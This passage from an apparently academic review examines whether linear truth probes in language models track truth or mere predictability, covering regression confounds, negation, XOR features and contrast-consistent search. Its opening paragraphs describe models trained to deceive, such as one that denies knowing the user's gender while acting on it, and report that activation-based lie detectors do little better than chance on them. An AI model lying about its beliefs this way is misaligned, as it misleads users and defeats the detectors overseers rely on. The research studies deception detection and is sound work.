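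The researchers also trained 13 models to hide something. One treats the user as a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning states both the belief that the user is a woman and the decision to deny it, so the researchers had evidence of the belief that did not depend on the model's answer.

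The detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of .81 to .85 on prompted lies told by the original models, but .50 to .65 on the trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning reached .82, but Cooney and colleagues point out that their method of checking beliefs favours it, because they selected models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning.

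They also describe a circularity that no design fully removes. Researchers can't verify a hidden belief without some way of detecting it, so they can only test detectors on lies that some method can already detect. Their survey of seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Earlier failures to detect lies in such models are therefore hard to interpret.

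### Why statistical adjustment is weak

A researcher who has not balanced the statements might try to separate truth from predictability afterwards with a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁T + β₂L + error

Here the score comes from the probe, T is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and L is the model's log-probability for the statement. The coefficient β₁ estimates how much truth changes the score among statements with the same log-probability.

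When truth and log-probability are strongly correlated, few statements provide that comparison. If their correlation is *r*, the variance of the estimate of β₁ grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − *r*²)

compared with a set of the same size in which the two are uncorrelated. The table applies this formula to Marks and Tegmark's correlations. Its last column gives the number of uncorrelated statements that would provide the same precision as 1,000 of those in the row.

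| Statements | Correlation | Variance multiplied by | Equivalent of 1,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative | .85 | 3.6 | 278 |
| Spanish words, affirmative | .95 | 10.3 | 98 |
| Cities, negated | −.63 | 1.7 | 603 |
| Spanish words, negated | −.89 | 4.8 | 208 |
| Cities, half negated | .11 | 1.01 | 988 |
| Spanish words, half negated | .03 | 1.00 | 999 |

The last two rows assume that log-probability has the same average and spread in affirmative and negated statements, so the combined correlation is the average of the two. For cities, this is (.85 − .63)/2 = .11. If "not" lowers the log-probability of every statement by about the same amount, adding polarity to the regression corrects for that. Negated statements don't help much unless they are mixed with affirmative ones, because truth and predictability are still strongly related within them, only in the opposite direction.

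More data can make up for lost precision, but it can't correct the bias that arises when log-probability is an imperfect measure of predictability. It probably is imperfect, because length and rare names also affect it.

Suppose a probe follows predictability exactly and responds to truth only through it. Let truth and predictability correlate at *r* = .95, and let log-probability share λ = 90 per cent of its variance with predictability, with the rest being unrelated noise. If all the variables have the same spread, even an unlimited number of statements would give

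β₁ = *r*(1 − λ) / (1 − *r*²λ) = (.95 × .1) / (1 − .9025 × .9) ≈ .51

The coefficient for log-probability would be .49. A probe with no separate response to truth would then seem to follow truth and predictability about equally. With a correlation of .11, the spurious effect of truth shrinks to about .01. Balancing the statements before training and testing is therefore much safer than adjusting the results afterwards.

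Research on grammar offers a way to control for probability. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes probes trained on three sets of sentences. The first set is chosen without regard to probability. The second combines the most probable fifth of the grammatical sentences with the least probable fifth of the ungrammatical ones, and the third combines improbable grammatical sentences with probable ungrammatical ones. If a probe detects only probability, training it on the third set should make it perform badly on other sentences.

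Researchers could likewise train a truth probe on improbable truths and probable falsehoods, then test it on ordinary statements. A probe that had learned only probability would score improbable statements as true, so it would usually rank ordinary falsehoods above ordinary truths.

### What negated statements leave open

Balanced negation rules out a probe that tracks only whether the city and country match, but not one that combines match with polarity. A city statement is true when exactly one of two conditions holds: the city and country match, or the statement contains "not". This combination is called exclusive or (XOR).

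A nonlinear probe, such as Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network, can compute the XOR itself. A linear probe can't, but it can use an XOR that the model has already computed, and models seem to compute many. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024), a LessWrong post, describes experiments that support the claim that models linearly represent the XOR of two features even without an obvious use for it, though the experiments were meant to disprove it. A probe could therefore separate all four kinds of city statement perfectly by using an XOR that plays no part in how the model assesses claims.

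Combining match with polarity shows whether such a statement is true if "match" means that the city really is in the country, but not if it means only that the two names often occur together. Sydney is closely associated with "capital of Australia", for example, but it is not the capital. A probe that combines association with polarity would wrongly label "The capital of Australia is Sydney" true and "The capital of Australia is not Sydney" false. Marks and Tegmark say that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. Adding "not" to the same facts doesn't change this.

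Vicidomini's results show how large the match signal can be. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction found in affirmative statements had an AUROC of .981 on new affirmative statements and .079 on negated ones. The truth directions for the two polarities had a cosine similarity of −.415. If the general truth direction **g** and the match direction **s** are perpendicular, this similarity equals

(|**g**|² − |**s**|²) / (|**g**|² + |**s**|²)

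which makes **s** about 1.6 times as long as **g**. The general direction still reached .954 on negated statements, so the weaker signal was there to find. But every statement in that test used association and fact in the usual way, so the result doesn't tell us which of them the model had combined with "not".

### Where the comparison with the N400 breaks down

Researchers fit a probe to truth labels, so its success at separating true from false sentences is less surprising than a difference in the N400, a brain response that occurs without any such fitting. A probe's success therefore needs stricter controls.

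Trying many layers and keeping the best one can also raise a probe's score by chance. Vicidomini measured this effect by randomly swapping "true" and "false" within each pair and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layer. With these random labels, the best AUROC averaged .588, and 5 per cent of the runs exceeded .664. The real labels gave .938, which chance can't plausibly explain. The test can't show whether the probe tracks truth or predictability, because swapping the labels breaks their link with both. ERP researchers face a milder version of the selection problem when they choose among possible time windows for the N400.

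Some probing methods make little use of truth labels. Contrast-consistent search takes pairs such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" and, without labels for which sentence is true, looks for a direction that gives the two sentences confident probabilities adding up to 1. Schouten and Bloem (2025) analyse this method in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* and argue that what matters is how the sum of the two sentences' activations compares with their difference. Along the right direction, the sum should be near zero and the difference large.

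With the average for each polarity removed, the true sentence in this example has activations **g** + **s** and the false one has −**g** + **s**. Subtracting them gives 2**g** and adding them gives 2**s**, so the method should find the general truth direction and reject the match direction. Vicidomini's method also needs almost no labels, but its pairs change a content word, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Their difference is 2(**g** + **s**), which mixes truth with match. A method that does without labels therefore removes the confound only if its pairs separate truth from match. Such a method can also be inaccurate. In Llama-2-7B, contrast-consistent search classified 99 per cent of city statements correctly but only 54 per cent of the items in one set of inference problems.

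Probing researchers can read a model's probabilities directly, while psychologists can only estimate a reader's expectations, but they still have to choose which probabilities to control for. Marks and Tegmark's correlations come from the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but many of their probes use the 13-billion-parameter version, which may assign different probabilities. A probe at layer 7 might also track an early prediction that later layers revise, and controlling for the model's final output probabilities would not fully remove the effect of that prediction.

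The two fields are more alike in their null results, which are evidence about the signal measured and not about everything in the brain or the model. Fischler's participants judged negated sentences correctly although their N400 did not reflect truth, and Jayabahu could read the true value from activations on which another probe had failed. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that truth could be stored nonlinearly or spread over several tokens, where their probes would miss it.

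Even when a probe succeeds, the information it detects may not affect the model's answers. When Ying and colleagues moved activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Moving them along the general direction, which classified all the kinds well, made performance slightly worse, so the model may not rely on that direction.

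### Whether predictability should be removed at all

Truth and predictability overlap partly because models have learned facts. A model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is in" partly because it has learned where Paris is. Azaria and Mitchell suggested that models need some internal notion of truth to predict the words that follow. If so, removing everything correlated with predictability would also remove much of the model's factual knowledge, and a probe could fail because the control was too strict.

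When a true and a false statement are matched on probability, the model may not have learned which one is true. Servedio and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the true version to have low perplexity, but the matched falsehood must then have low perplexity too. This excludes facts that the model has learned firmly and for which it assigns every alternative a low probability. That may be one reason only 116 animal statements remained for Llama 2.

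Checking that a model or reader knows each fact can make truth harder to separate from predictability. Vicidomini counted a fact as known if the model's own completion of the sentence began with the true word or contained it within a few tokens. This largely selects sentences in which the true word is also the expected one, as did Hald and colleagues' choice to keep facts that Dutch readers completed correctly. The better the check, the more strongly truth and predictability correlate in the remaining statements.

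Researchers can avoid both problems by checking that the model gets a fact right in one context, then testing the probe in another where the falsehood can be the more likely output. Von Klinski and colleagues did this with personas, and Cooney and colleagues did it with prompts that asked for lies.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to subtract predictability from a probe's score and call the remainder truth, but it doesn't justify skipping the control for predictability. Knowing facts helps a model predict text, but so does knowing which errors people repeat and what a prompt asks for. A probe is most useful where these kinds of knowledge would lead the model to predict different words, and a set of statements in which truth and predictability always agree contains no such cases.
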